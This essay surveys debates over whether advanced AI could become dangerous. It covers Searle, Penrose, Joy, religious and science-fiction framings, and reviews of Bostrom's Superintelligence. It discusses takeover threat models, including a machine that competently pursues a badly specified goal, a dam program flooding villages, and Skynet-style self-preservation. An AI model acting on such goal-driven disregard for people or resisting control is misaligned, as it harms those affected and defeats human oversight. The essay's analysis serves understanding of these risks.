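Searle's review of Kurzweil shows the gap most clearly because he granted, for the sake of argument, every advance in computing that Kurzweil's book forecast. He then called these advances irrelevant to the questions about consciousness and cognition that, in his view, really concern us.

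Searle's main example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. He explained that the machine examined 200 million positions a second and followed the possible moves and replies about twelve levels deep. It gave each final position a score based on some 8,000 factors, then worked backwards to find the move that led to the best score. This process did not involve knowing that the symbols stood for chess pieces. Searle concluded that Deep Blue mattered no more to human chess than a steel robot that nobody could tackle would matter to human football.

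That is right about sport, since people play and watch football for human reasons. Anywhere else, a steel robot that nobody can stop is a serious problem for the people in its way, even if it has no idea what football is.

A critic who argues that a machine cannot outperform or harm us because it does not understand must also assume that outperforming or harming us requires understanding. Searle gave no argument for this assumption, and Deep Blue is evidence against it in chess. He in fact rejected it in a letter to the Review in June 1990, where he accepted that engineers could in principle make machines that do better than people at many tasks. His 1999 review was therefore consistent, and it was a fair attack on what Kurzweil had said about consciousness, but it did not rebut the forecast of superhuman machines.

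Searle's comparison with digestion illustrates the same point. He wrote that a perfect computer simulation of a stomach won't digest a pizza, so a perfect simulation of a brain needn't be conscious. But a program that simulates an accountant produces real sums, and one that simulates a chess player produces real moves. A simulation can be as good as the original when all we want is an answer or a plan, whereas digestion requires a physical change to the pizza.

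Kurzweil replied that a properly designed artificial stomach could digest the pizza, and that he was proposing "functionally equivalent" re-creations of the brain. Searle asked whether they would be equivalent at producing behaviour or at producing consciousness, which Kurzweil's letter had not made clear. Kurzweil also accused him of thinking that nothing can be conscious unless it squirts neurotransmitters, although Searle's review had explicitly allowed for a different chemistry. Searle's arguments were stronger on these points, but Kurzweil was right that the review barely mentioned his main proposal, to learn how intelligence works by examining brains in microscopic detail. Kurzweil ended his letter by predicting that machine intelligence would vastly expand in breadth and depth, but Searle's reply was about consciousness.

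### Searle on Bostrom

In October 2014 Searle reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the same magazine, and this time he drew a conclusion about danger. He wrote that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so there is no real danger of their rising up and killing us by themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on making advanced AI safe, quotes the passage in its reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015).

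Searle reasoned that people fear a superintelligence with malicious motives. He argued that malice has to be real to be dangerous, that real motives require consciousness, and that computers are not conscious. He anticipated the question of why behaviour isn't enough, and agreed that it is enough for flying aeroplanes, driving cars and winning at chess. He thought consciousness was essential only for malice.

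Searle's mistake comes at the start, because Bostrom's argument concerns a machine that very competently pursues a badly chosen goal, with no malice involved. MIRI pointed out that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether it has any experiences. In a footnote, Bostrom named Searle, disagreed with him about whether a machine could have real thoughts about things, and added that the question "seems irrelevant to the concerns of this book". Searle mentioned neither passage. His review fails the first of the four questions for reading a review, which is whether the reviewer states the claim correctly.

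Searle also made a concession that weakens his argument. He found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human they recognise. If robots without consciousness could do that, their lack of consciousness doesn't keep us safe. Searle would need to show that nobody could give a machine a lethal goal by accident. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine summarised Searle as holding that computers endanger us only if people misuse them, as people can misuse fire or nuclear reactions; however, fires and reactors also kill people by accident.

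Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that Searle was wrong because the danger of AI is in its behaviour. A car can run over a pedestrian without hating them, and Hibbard noted that Google had gone to great lengths to make its self-driving cars safe.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, explained how AI could cause harm without malice. His concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values, because nothing in the objective counts against doing so. Suppose a program runs a dam with the objective of earning as much as possible from electricity. That objective depends on the price of power and the flow through the turbines, but not on the water level in the villages downstream. If flooding a village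 would earn slightly more, the program will flood it. A better planner with the same objective would find more such opportunities.

MIRI also cited a real case from 2012, when faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million. This is good evidence that software can do a lot of damage without wanting anything. A separate step in Bostrom's argument is that software could outwit people who were trying to stop it, and the Knight Capital case isn't evidence for that.

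Someone could defend Searle's verdict by arguing that nothing can plan as well as a human unless it is conscious. MIRI conceded that this might be true, since nobody knows what problem consciousness evolved to solve. If it is, machines will either become conscious or never plan as well as we do. But this is a prediction about machines' abilities, so we can test it by observing what they do. Searle himself could hardly use this argument, because his Chinese room thought experiment describes perfect performance without understanding.

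The philosopher David Chalmers had already suggested avoiding the dispute by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour, in a passage quoted in the online discussion *Searle vs Bostrom* (Forumite, 2022). On his view, systems that produce apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not they are truly conscious or intelligent. Even so, The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) judged Searle's review persuasive. A letter to The New York Review praised it for exposing confusions in how people talk about information and computation, but even if it did, that wouldn't make a powerful machine safe.

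### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose did try to supply the missing premise. He argued that people can do something in mathematics that no computer could ever do.

1. A formal system is a fixed set of starting assumptions, called axioms, with fixed rules for deriving further statements. A computer can check every step of a derivation.
2. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, a statement that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement".
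3. If the system proved that statement, the statement would be false, and the system would have proved a falsehood.
4. So if the system proves only truths, it can't prove the statement, and the statement is true.
5. A human mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that the statement is true.
6. A computer that proves theorems by following a program amounts to a formal system, so there is always a truth that we can see and the computer can't prove.
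7. Human mathematical insight is therefore not a computation.

Penrose inferred that, since the brain is a physical object, physics must contain something that no computer can simulate. He suggested that physicists would find it when they revised quantum mechanics to fit Einstein's theory of gravity. Maynard Smith saw little support for the idea that brains use quantum effects in this way.

The first four steps are sound mathematics, but step 5 relies on an unstated assumption. The mathematician knows that the statement is true only if she knows that the system never proves a falsehood. People are reasonably sure of that for ordinary arithmetic, but nobody could be sure of it for a program as complicated as a human mathematician. Without that knowledge, she can prove only that *if* the system is consistent, then the statement is true, and a computer can prove that too. McCarthy noted that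 in 1986 a researcher named Shankar had used a theorem-proving program to prove a version of Gödel's theorem.

McCarthy mainly replied with an imaginary conversation. Penrose asks a program which logical system it uses, so he can state a truth it can't prove. The program asks Penrose to name his system first. When Penrose says he doesn't use a fixed one, the program answers that it can use any system he likes. It can, for instance, add the assumption that its current system is consistent, which makes the system stronger. The stronger system has its own unprovable truth, but the program can repeat the step as many times as Penrose can. McCarthy compared Penrose's challenge to a contest to name the largest number in which the program has to go first.

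Moravec (1995), in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, turned Penrose's argument against him with the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." If Penrose believes it, he is making a mistake. Everyone else can therefore see that it is true, but he can't agree without contradicting himself. Moravec's fictional Penrose objects that this is only the old liar paradox. The sentence does lack the precision of Gödel's construction, but it shows that a reasoner may be unable to accept some truth about itself and still be as intelligent as those who can.

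Human mathematicians also make mistakes. Maynard Smith agreed with Penrose about what having a mathematical idea feels like, but admitted that he was sometimes sure of ideas that turned out to be false. Gödel's theorem limits systems that never contradict themselves, so it doesn't show that fallible people can do something that fallible programs can't.

Even if Penrose's argument worked, it would give little reason to doubt that machines could become powerful. McCarthy observed that Gödel's statements are exotic and that most mathematics can be done without them. A machine that could never establish that one was true might still design weapons or run a company better than any person.

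### The proofs of 2026

In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic published its own refutation and reported that one of its models had found the core algorithm without human input.

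These results don't refute Penrose's argument from Gödel, which is about truths that cannot be proved in whatever formal system the computer uses. A computer has checked OpenAI's two proofs, so they are proofs within a formal system. Penrose never needed to deny that a computer could find such proofs, because a program that listed every possible proof would reach them given unlimited time.

Neal (1990), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, described in an online discussion what would count as evidence for Penrose's view that the brain does something no computer can do. His example was the problem of deciding whether a given set of rules for replacing strings of letters can turn one string into another. Mathematicians have proved that no program can solve every case of this problem. Neal imagined Penrose announcing that he could, then answering case after case correctly and in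 a reasonable time. That would give us good reason to think Penrose was right about his own brain. Nobody has ever shown such an ability, and an AI's success with other problems wouldn't show whether anyone could have it.

In his review of Moravec, Penrose also made the broader claim that computers would never achieve "genuine understanding, insight, or intelligence", however powerful they became, and that people would continue to provide the guidance. The 2026 results are strong evidence against this. A program that listed every possible proof would take longer than the age of the universe to reach anything like these results. A system that reaches them in days must be very good at choosing which ideas to pursue, a skill mathematicians usually attribute to insight.

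A defender of Penrose could answer that the models borrowed human insight by learning from human papers. This objection has some merit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. But human mathematicians also learn from other people's papers, and no published paper contained the 3-SAT algorithm.

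The defender could instead say that the machines found the proofs without understanding them. That may be true, since we can't tell from a proof whether its author has experiences. But the defender has then given up Penrose's view for Searle's, and Penrose himself thought that computers could take over if Searle was right.

### Uploading and machine heirs

Consciousness matters a great deal to anyone considering moving their mind into a computer. In Moravec's account, a robot surgeon simulates a small part of the patient's brain and gives the patient a button that switches from the brain tissue to the simulation. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves to the next layer. Penrose replied that the patient might notice nothing because their awareness was itself slipping away. The test relies on what the patient reports, and a simulation that felt nothing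 would report the same.

Searle found a similar weakness in Kurzweil's argument. By Searle's account, Kurzweil predicted that machines would claim to be conscious and that people would come to believe them, but he didn't say he knew that the machines would be conscious. Even if that prediction about public opinion is right, it isn't a good reason to have your brain removed. If Searle is right about programs, the operation would kill the patient and leave behind a copy convincing enough that the patient's friends wouldn't know.

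Kurzweil argued that implants already replace parts of the nervous system in deaf people, so surgeons could replace the rest bit by bit. Searle answered that this argument abandons Kurzweil's main thesis, that we would become software, because an implant that does the physical work of nerve tissue is more than a program. His answer does not settle whether a different kind of artificial brain could preserve a person.

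In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil* (Moravec, 1999), Moravec argued that a program would be conscious because a mind that can attribute feelings to others can also attribute them to itself, which gives it an inner life. Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had objected that if a mind requires only the right interpretation, someone could find one in the jostling particles of a rock. Moravec accepted this, adding only that such interpretations are too complex for us to use, so we never meet those minds. Most people would want a less strange theory before agreeing to the surgery.

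Whether machines would be conscious also affects whether they would be worthy heirs. Moravec asked people to accept being replaced because the robots would be our children. If the robots feel nothing, they could fill the galaxy with activity with nobody there to enjoy it. Penrose called that future "dismal", and it gives people a stronger reason to worry about being displaced. If the machines do have feelings, people would also have to consider their welfare. MIRI compared the problem to living near bears. Finding out whether bears are conscious would change how we ought to treat them, but it wouldn't obviously change the advice on how to avoid being eaten.

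## Why were the forecasts compared to religion and science fiction?

In *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, a review of Moravec's *Robot* for the magazine Lingua Franca, Jim Holt (1998) called the plan to move human minds into machines "the latest manifestation of the ancient cult of Orpheus". Orphics held that our true life is among the stars, that our bodies tie us to the earth and that people reach ecstasy by renouncing the body. The comparison was fair, because Moravec had told a reporter that he resented his own bodily drives, and he wrote of souls "transmigrating" into robots. Holt also placed robots in the "banal literary culture of science fiction". Critics have made both comparisons ever since.

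Holt's reasons for doubting the forecast were separate from both comparisons, and he brought up Orpheus to argue that Moravec's idea was less lurid than it sounded. He said a computer as powerful as a brain would take a few dozen copies of Deep Blue, though he accepted that this problem might be temporary. He also said that programs had no common sense, and that even the best medical one would prescribe penicillin for a broken bicycle. Finally, he saw no profit in a robot that could do everything a person can, because unskilled labour already produces people cheaply. This last reason is the weakest, since an employer who pays wages would gain from any robot that did the same work for less.

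### Bill Joy's warning

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, traced his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in autumn 1998. He was sitting with Searle when Kurzweil came over and the two men resumed an argument. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle answered that this couldn't happen because the robots couldn't be conscious. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay in Wired magazine, Joy (2000) recalled that he had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but now an inventor he respected was telling him that they might arrive soon.

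Respect for an inventor is weak evidence, but Joy also had evidence from his own field. As a chip designer, he had expected computers to stop improving at their usual rate in about 2010. Recent work on molecular electronics persuaded him that this progress could continue for another 30 years, making the machines of 2030 a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.

Joy's main argument was that a robot, an engineered organism or a molecular machine that can reproduce may soon become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Building nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and, for a time, closely guarded information. Joy feared that the new technologies would require only knowledge, so a small group or a single person could cause mass destruction.

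Joy had friends read a passage quoted in Kurzweil's book about people who let machines make more and more of their decisions, until switching the machines off would amount to suicide. He then watched them turn the page and learn that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Friends who had agreed with the passage learned nothing new about machines from this. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions criminally insane, but wrote that calling him a Luddite "does not dismiss his argument".

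Joy also remembered the Borg, the destructive half-robotic creatures of *Star Trek*, and a Frank Herbert novel in which a grieving biologist releases a plague. Such disasters are a staple of science fiction, so he asked why he hadn't worried about them earlier. He had grown up on Robert Heinlein, Isaac Asimov and *Star Trek*, where ethical humans were in charge of the future. By his own account, then, years of science fiction had not inclined him to believe in dangerous robots.

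The essay attracted a lot of attention. Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, mentioned the "buzz" and Joy's interview on CNN. The technology writer Dixon (2000) asked in the headline of *Our Technological Future* whether that future would be "Star Trek or Terminator?"

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid wrote the most substantial reply, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They compared the forecasts to both religion and science fiction, though their case didn't depend on these comparisons. They recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts had expected a reactor in every home while pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse, and that each side waited for "nirvana, or Armageddon". They also dismissed "Terminator-like fantasies" of robot armies.

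Brown and Duguid argued that forecasters look at technology and leave out people. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties had slowed nuclear power to a crawl, and in the previous year consumer boycotts had done much the same to genetically modified food. They also accused futurologists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", or assuming that every later step is trivial once somebody has taken the first. One example was Joy's leap from molecules that copy themselves to a robot species. They still thanked Joy for the warning. They thought Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation, and H. G. Wells had helped to prevent the futures they predicted by alarming people into action.

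This is a good objection because it identifies a premise Joy needed, that people would fail to react in time. It is less reassuring when a single mistake could be fatal. People turned against nuclear power partly because of accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which the rest of the world survived and could learn from. Brown and Duguid also relied on the limits of machines in 2000, writing that robots couldn't learn in any significant way and that computers could talk only by avoiding the full complexity of language, neither of which is still true. In a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they complained of the tunnel vision of "technological prophecy" but still argued that society and technology shape each other.

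Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, criticized the forecasts without comparing them to religion or films. According to the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he pointed out that faster chips don't necessarily become smarter ones. He also argued that we can't say even now whether cars have been good for us, so we can't decide in advance which technologies to give up. This second argument supports neither side, because if we can't predict a technology's harms, we can't predict that it will be safe either.

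### The reviews of *The Singularity Is Near*

Kurzweil made the religious comparison easy. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he capitalized "Singularity" and called himself a "Singularitarian". He also included a photograph of himself wearing a cardboard sign with the book's title, like a street preacher announcing the end of the world.

The Financial Times review, reprinted in the Los Angeles Times as *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*, said Kurzweil "sounds like a religious evangelist" and foresees "a kind of Second Coming", with a Noah's ark for true believers only. The reviewer quoted nothing from Kurzweil about shutting out unbelievers. The review did quote a definition of a Singularitarian as someone who understands the Singularity and reflects on what it means for their own life, but that definition doesn't specify who will benefit. The reviewer added that the idea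 appealed to Hollywood scriptwriters in need of inspiration. The review's best objection, which is unrelated to either comparison, is that inventions reach ordinary life very slowly, and many never arrive because nobody invests in them or wants them.

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction novelist, had reviewed the book the previous November in *The Next Big Thing?* for the Los Angeles Times. He found the tone "almost evangelical" and joked about "the Rapture of the Nerds". He also asked, "Does this Rapture have to happen?", and compared computing to aviation, which went from the first powered flight to the moon in one lifetime. Anybody extending that trend would have expected most people to own planes by 2000, but growth levelled off, and Benford thought computing might do the same. He also expected some people to refuse the upgrades on religious or aesthetic grounds. He still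 called the arguments impressive.

Other reviewers discussed the book's contents. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) thought it a good book that failed to deal adequately with the dangers of AI, although Kurzweil had described the threats from genetic engineering and nanotechnology in detail. In a review titled *The Singularity is Near*, Kevin Kelly of Wired (signing as KK) found the claims outrageous but so heavily documented that they deserved an equally careful response from critics.

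Some religious comparisons were favorable. Williams's (2011) friendly review in Philosophy Now, *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, suggested that if Kurzweil is right, our great-grandchildren will regard his book as we regard the Torah. A religious comparison can express admiration or contempt, so readers can't judge the quality of a forecast from the comparison alone.

### Where "the rapture of the nerds" came from

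Many evangelical Christians believe in the Rapture, when Christ will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces the phrase "the Rapture for nerds" to a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), and a New York Times article credited MacLeod himself. But in The WELL's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion, the novelist Charles Stross said MacLeod had told of picking it up elsewhere, though Stross couldn't remember where. Stross and Doctorow had just used the phrase as the title of a comic novel.

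Enthusiasts made a similar joke about themselves. Red Herring (1999), a technology business magazine, reported that the Extropians, a Californian group who hoped to overcome death through technology, jokingly called the coming changes "the technorapture". So the phrase probably didn't begin as an insult from outsiders.

In MacLeod's novel the singularity has already happened, so the joke is not evidence that it won't. Some people have turned themselves into superhuman minds, and the narrator who mocks them belongs to a force that guards everyone else against the descendants of those minds. Shalizi's enthusiastic review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, listed conflict between intelligent species among the book's serious themes.

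### Three arguments in one comparison

In *dude you broke the future* (2018), Stross wrote that "if it looks like a religion it's probably a religion". He said he was giving up on the singularity as a way to explain the world, partly because he saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed machines were coming soon and thought that almost nobody outside a few university departments wanted them. He was wrong about the demand, since OpenAI had already set out to build AGI. Still, readers can check both claims, and the remark about religion adds no support for either.

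People who compare a forecast to a religion may mean any of three things:

1. People believe the forecast for religious reasons, such as fear of death or the influence of a Christian culture.
2. The forecast has the structure of a religious story, with a corrupt present, a sudden break and a new life for the chosen.
3. The forecast is therefore false.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison between the structure of the AI forecasts and that of religious apocalypses, under the name "apocalyptic AI". In the Jewish and Christian apocalypses, people feel alienated from a bad world until God intervenes to overthrow their oppressors, create a perfect new world and raise the righteous in glorified bodies. Geraci found the same promises in popular books on AI, with evolution or technological progress fulfilling them instead of God and computers providing the new bodies.

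The anthropologist Beth Singler studied transhumanists at a two-day conference at a British university, where about 60 people heard that technology could end suffering. She described their outlook as existential hope. When she suggested that their search for an ultimate basis of goodness sounded like talk about God, they strongly denied it.

She found existential despair on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Her main example was Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a member posted in 2010. In it, a future superintelligence punishes everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help build it. Some members noticed the resemblance to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the prudent bet, and others remembered the punishing God of Sunday school. Yudkowsky banned the topic, saying the post had caused some readers "actual psychological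 damage".

In a 2016 survey of the forum, 84% of respondents held no religious views, but only 30% came from families without any. Religious habits of thought may therefore have outlasted religious belief. But one conference and one forum are a small sample, and Roko's Basilisk is not part of the five-step argument for AI risk. Singler studied how people express hope and fear, and her findings support the first two claims in the list but are not relevant to the third.

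Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) emphasises motives more. Its chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil telling an audience in 2024 that medicine will soon give people back more than a year of life for every year they live. Kurzweil said that dying before then "would be a setback", but that he would leave instructions for the robots to go through his belongings. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of Becker's book, Farrell (2025) compares people like Yudkowsky to the alchemists, who also hoped to be rich and live for ever. The Emperor Rudolf II wasted his realm's money on their search for the Philosopher's Stone.

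Farrell's comparison is a useful warning that rich patrons can keep a field going for years without results, but it doesn't show that the field's goal is impossible. Alchemists failed to turn one element into another, but their greed had no bearing on whether it could be done, and twentieth-century physicists did it using different methods.

Hughes offers a similar reason for caution in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*. He argues that people once expressed the wish to transform human life only through religion and magic, and that the Enlightenment directed it into science, including efforts to improve health and lengthen life. The same wish therefore lies behind both faith healing and vaccines. A religious structure also doesn't make a forecast false. The nuclear war that people feared in the 1950s would have looked very much like Armageddon,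 but the weapons to fight it existed.

### When a belief's origin is evidence

The origin of a belief matters if the person would have held it whether or not it was true. A man might fear death so much that he is 90% likely to predict a cure for ageing if one is coming, and just as likely if none is. His prediction should multiply a reader's odds of a cure by the ratio of these two probabilities, which is 1, so it should not change what the reader believes. If he were only 30% likely to predict a cure when none was coming, the ratio would be 3 and the reader's odds should triple.

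If a critic shows that the man predicting a cure is terrified of death, his prediction may no longer count as evidence. The reader is then left with their earlier estimate of the chance of a cure, which needn't be low. To treat the prediction as evidence against a cure, the critic would have to show that the man is more likely to make it when no cure is coming than when one is. His motives, like an author's financial interests, also matter less once he publishes his reasons.

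Kevin Kelly's best-known remark on the subject is an argument of this legitimate kind. According to a New York Times article that a reader quoted on The WELL, Kelly said that forecasters of utopia always expect it to arrive within their own lifetimes. If he is right, the dates they predict reflect their ages more than the technology. This is a good reason to be suspicious of Kurzweil's timetable for living indefinitely, but a much weaker reason to reject the claim that machines will surpass us at some point.

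Fear of death is also a poor explanation for the belief that AI will kill everyone. A critic could propose a different cause, such as anxiety or the excitement of having a terrible secret, but would need evidence that it led to the belief. Joy's views are hard to explain this way. He had spent 25 years building computer systems, believed that engineering made life better and had a senior job at a technology company, so nearly all his interests favoured believing that computers were safe.

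The likeness in structure can also be a reasonable ground for some initial doubt, since prophets have often announced the end of the world and have always been wrong. How much doubt depends on whether the new forecaster reached the conclusion in the same way. Joy's readers could check his figures for computer chips, which they could not do with a prophet's revelation.

### Science fiction and the Terminator

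The link with science fiction is partly historical. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction lists a 1983 article by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, as the earliest use of "singularity" in this sense. In his later essay, Vinge referred readers to a Greg Bear novel that depicts the change happening within hours. Moravec wrote a piece for Omni magazine with the novelist Frederik Pohl. Kurzweil's 2005 book includes invented conversations with a machine from 2048 and a debate among bacteria two billion years ago. These devices help readers picture something unfamiliar, but they also make it easy for a reviewer to dismiss the whole book as fiction.

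The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best version of the objection in 2008. As quoted in The Daily Omnivore's *Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), he said that being able to visualise a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible, and gave domed cities and jet-pack commuting as examples of futures from his childhood that never came. He was right, but a vivid scene isn't evidence against a forecast either, so readers still have to assess the author's other reasons.

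Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, similarly concluded that science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments but not valid forecasts, because its makers produce drama for a mass audience. This is a fair reason for doubt, since drama needs villains and anyone who learned about AI from films will probably expect machines to have a villain's motives. Grba seems to make this mistake himself when he objects that a program with a fixed goal would have no reason to make domination its "ultimate purpose". In Bostrom's argument, control is only a means to whatever goal the machine already has.

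The most famous of these villains is Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films that tries to exterminate humanity to preserve itself. Goode (2018) observed in *Life, but not as we know it* that sensational news reports use the name as shorthand for the danger of advanced AI, while sober ones use it to mock anyone who has fallen for the hype. Both uses work because nearly every reader knows the story.

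Singler collected an example from October 2018, when the robotics company Boston Dynamics released a video of its humanoid robot Atlas leaping over obstacles. "Stop with this Madness remember Skynet???" wrote one person on Twitter, and another joked that the company had renamed Skynet for public relations. These people already knew the idea of a machine takeover, but a nimble robot is hardly evidence of one. The films had taught them to watch for strong metal bodies, while the argument for AI risk is mainly about planning and persuasion. Goode noted that the films he discussed also distort the argument by having the machine become self-aware and then rebel, which leads audiences back to the question of consciousness.

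Goode still defended "evocative stories". He thought that facts alone would never get the public to discuss something so technical and so far in the future, and that people could use even the clichés to get to more critical questions. Joy's experience partly supports him. The stories alone hadn't worried Joy, but after he heard an argument, he remembered them and began to ask why nobody was concerned.

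### The religious frame in 2026

Reviewers and journalists have continued to make both comparisons when discussing newer books. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, a review of Kurzweil's sequel *The Singularity Is Nearer*, takes its title from *Star Trek* and remarks that Kurzweil capitalises the Singularity "like the Rapture". In 2025 a New York Times review compared *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to a Scientology manual. In November 2026 NPR published an interview about Roose's new book under the headline *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence*.

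Holt and the Financial Times reviewer applied the comparison to authors who made predictions, whereas the NPR headline applied it to billionaire executives pursuing AGI, who have been fighting over the danger of rogue AI for a decade or more. Religious zeal in an author is a reason to check the author's arguments carefully, but it is more worrying in people building the machine, because they may carry on despite evidence that they should stop.

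## Why did Superintelligence get a more serious hearing in 2014?

In October 2013 the documentary filmmaker James Barrat published *Our Final Invention*, and in July 2014 Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Both men argued that a machine could improve itself until nobody could control it, and that it might then destroy us without hating us. Barrat's reviews were mostly favorable, but the best known were two blog posts and an opinion column. The Financial Times, the Guardian and the Economist all reviewed Bostrom's book within six weeks, and even critics who thought superintelligence was a long way off told their readers to think about it.

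### Barrat's reviewers

Seth Baum, who runs a small institute that studies global catastrophes, reviewed Barrat's *Our Final Invention* for Scientific American's guest blog. He disclosed that he knew Barrat, that the book cited his research and that he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI, which features heavily in the book. He liked the interviews with researchers and welcomed the book as an antidote to Kurzweil, whose tone he called "dangerously optimistic".

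Baum admitted that general-purpose AI was "essentially never in the news" and that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of a takeover. He replied that climate change was in the same position in the 1970s, but many neglected worries, unlike that one, turn out to be wrong. He also argued that a major AI event was much more likely than a major asteroid impact, which NASA already works on. This is a better argument for paying attention, though it depends on his estimate of the odds. His main complaint was that Barrat spent only about half a chapter on what anyone could do.

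On The New Yorker's website, the psychologist Gary Marcus questioned Barrat's premise that a machine with goals will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. He noted that existing AI had no such drives, but conceded that this might change as machines got smarter and that Barrat was right to raise the question. The blogger Peter (2014), in a review also titled *Our Final Invention*, found Barrat's book less rigorous than the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose ideas it presents. He thought Barrat was not curious enough about why so many experts disagreed, and would therefore change few minds among people who already had an opinion.

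### The first reviews of Bostrom

Bostrom's best-known example is a machine that converts the whole Earth into paperclips because its only goal is to make as many of them as possible. The first newspaper reviewers had more trouble with his prose than with examples like this. Clive Cookson, the science editor of the Financial Times, wrote that Bostrom's writing sometimes "veers into opaque language", but found that he made a convincing case for starting work now on giving machines good values. Bostrom's own Future of Humanity Institute reported that the newspaper put the book at the top of its summer science list.

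Caspar Henderson, in the Guardian, was more doubtful. He pointed out that even the best machines were intelligent only in a limited sense, and that hopes of AI soon overtaking people had first collapsed in the 1960s, but he thought it unwise to dismiss the possibility altogether. The Economist's reviewer complained of "speculations built upon plausible conjecture", but judged that introducing a second intelligent species would matter enough to deserve hard thinking, "even if the prospect of actually doing so seems ...".

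Bostrom had made this position easy to take. He wrote that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near, or on anyone being able to predict when one would come. A reviewer could therefore think superintelligent machines were a century away and still recommend the book, whereas Kurzweil's reviewers had to decide whether to believe his prediction of a singularity in 2045.

Reviewers still mentioned science fiction, but some used it to raise questions about the forecast rather than to avoid them. Ronald Bailey began Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* with Frank Herbert's *Dune*, in which anyone who builds a thinking machine is put to death. He then asked whether humanity should permit such machines, and concluded that Bostrom had made a strong case for treating their control as the "essential task of our age". Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy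 Us All* used *Back to the Future Part II*, which showed both flying cars and fax machines in 2015, to illustrate how hard it is to predict technology.

Searle's hostile review was about consciousness, but Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, disputed a premise essential to Bostrom's argument, that ethical behaviour is an especially difficult problem for AI research. Today's chatbots partly support Davis's view, since they can usually say what most people would consider decent, but getting a system to act on that knowledge reliably has proved harder.

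### Geist's critique

Edward Moore Geist, a nuclear security fellow at Stanford, wrote the most detailed attack, *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* (Geist, 2015), for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He agreed with Bostrom that machine consciousness is largely irrelevant to the danger and saw no barrier to human-level AI, but he rejected the next step, a sudden climb from human level to something unstoppable. He gave four reasons, mostly from the history of the field.

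1. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that worked by repeatedly reducing the distance between its current state and its goal. It could handle any puzzle that somebody had fully specified, but most practical problems are hard because nobody has specified them. Researchers concluded that a program's power lies in its knowledge and not in its method of reasoning. A machine therefore couldn't become superintelligent just by refining how it reasons.
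2. Knowledge has limits too. By the end of the 1980s, mathematical analyses had shown that even simple systems for storing knowledge can take exponential time to answer a question in the worst case. The more a machine knew, the longer it would need to use what it knew.
3. Inventions require experiments and many failures. Bostrom imagined a machine that works out how proteins fold, persuades a gullible person to mix some mail-order proteins, and ends up with microscopic weapons factories. Geist thought genius could not replace that much laboratory work.
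4. A machine that invents new concepts risks changing the meaning of its own goals, so no goal would stay fixed for long.

Geist's example for the last point was EURISKO, a program by the researcher Douglas Lenat that could rewrite its own concepts and rules. In 1981 Lenat entered it in a national tournament of a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Experienced players laughed at its odd fleet and then lost to it. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and it won again with a completely different fleet. But most of its ideas were stupid and Lenat had to weed them out, so he gave himself 60% of the credit. He eventually restricted its ability to modify itself because the changes kept damaging it.

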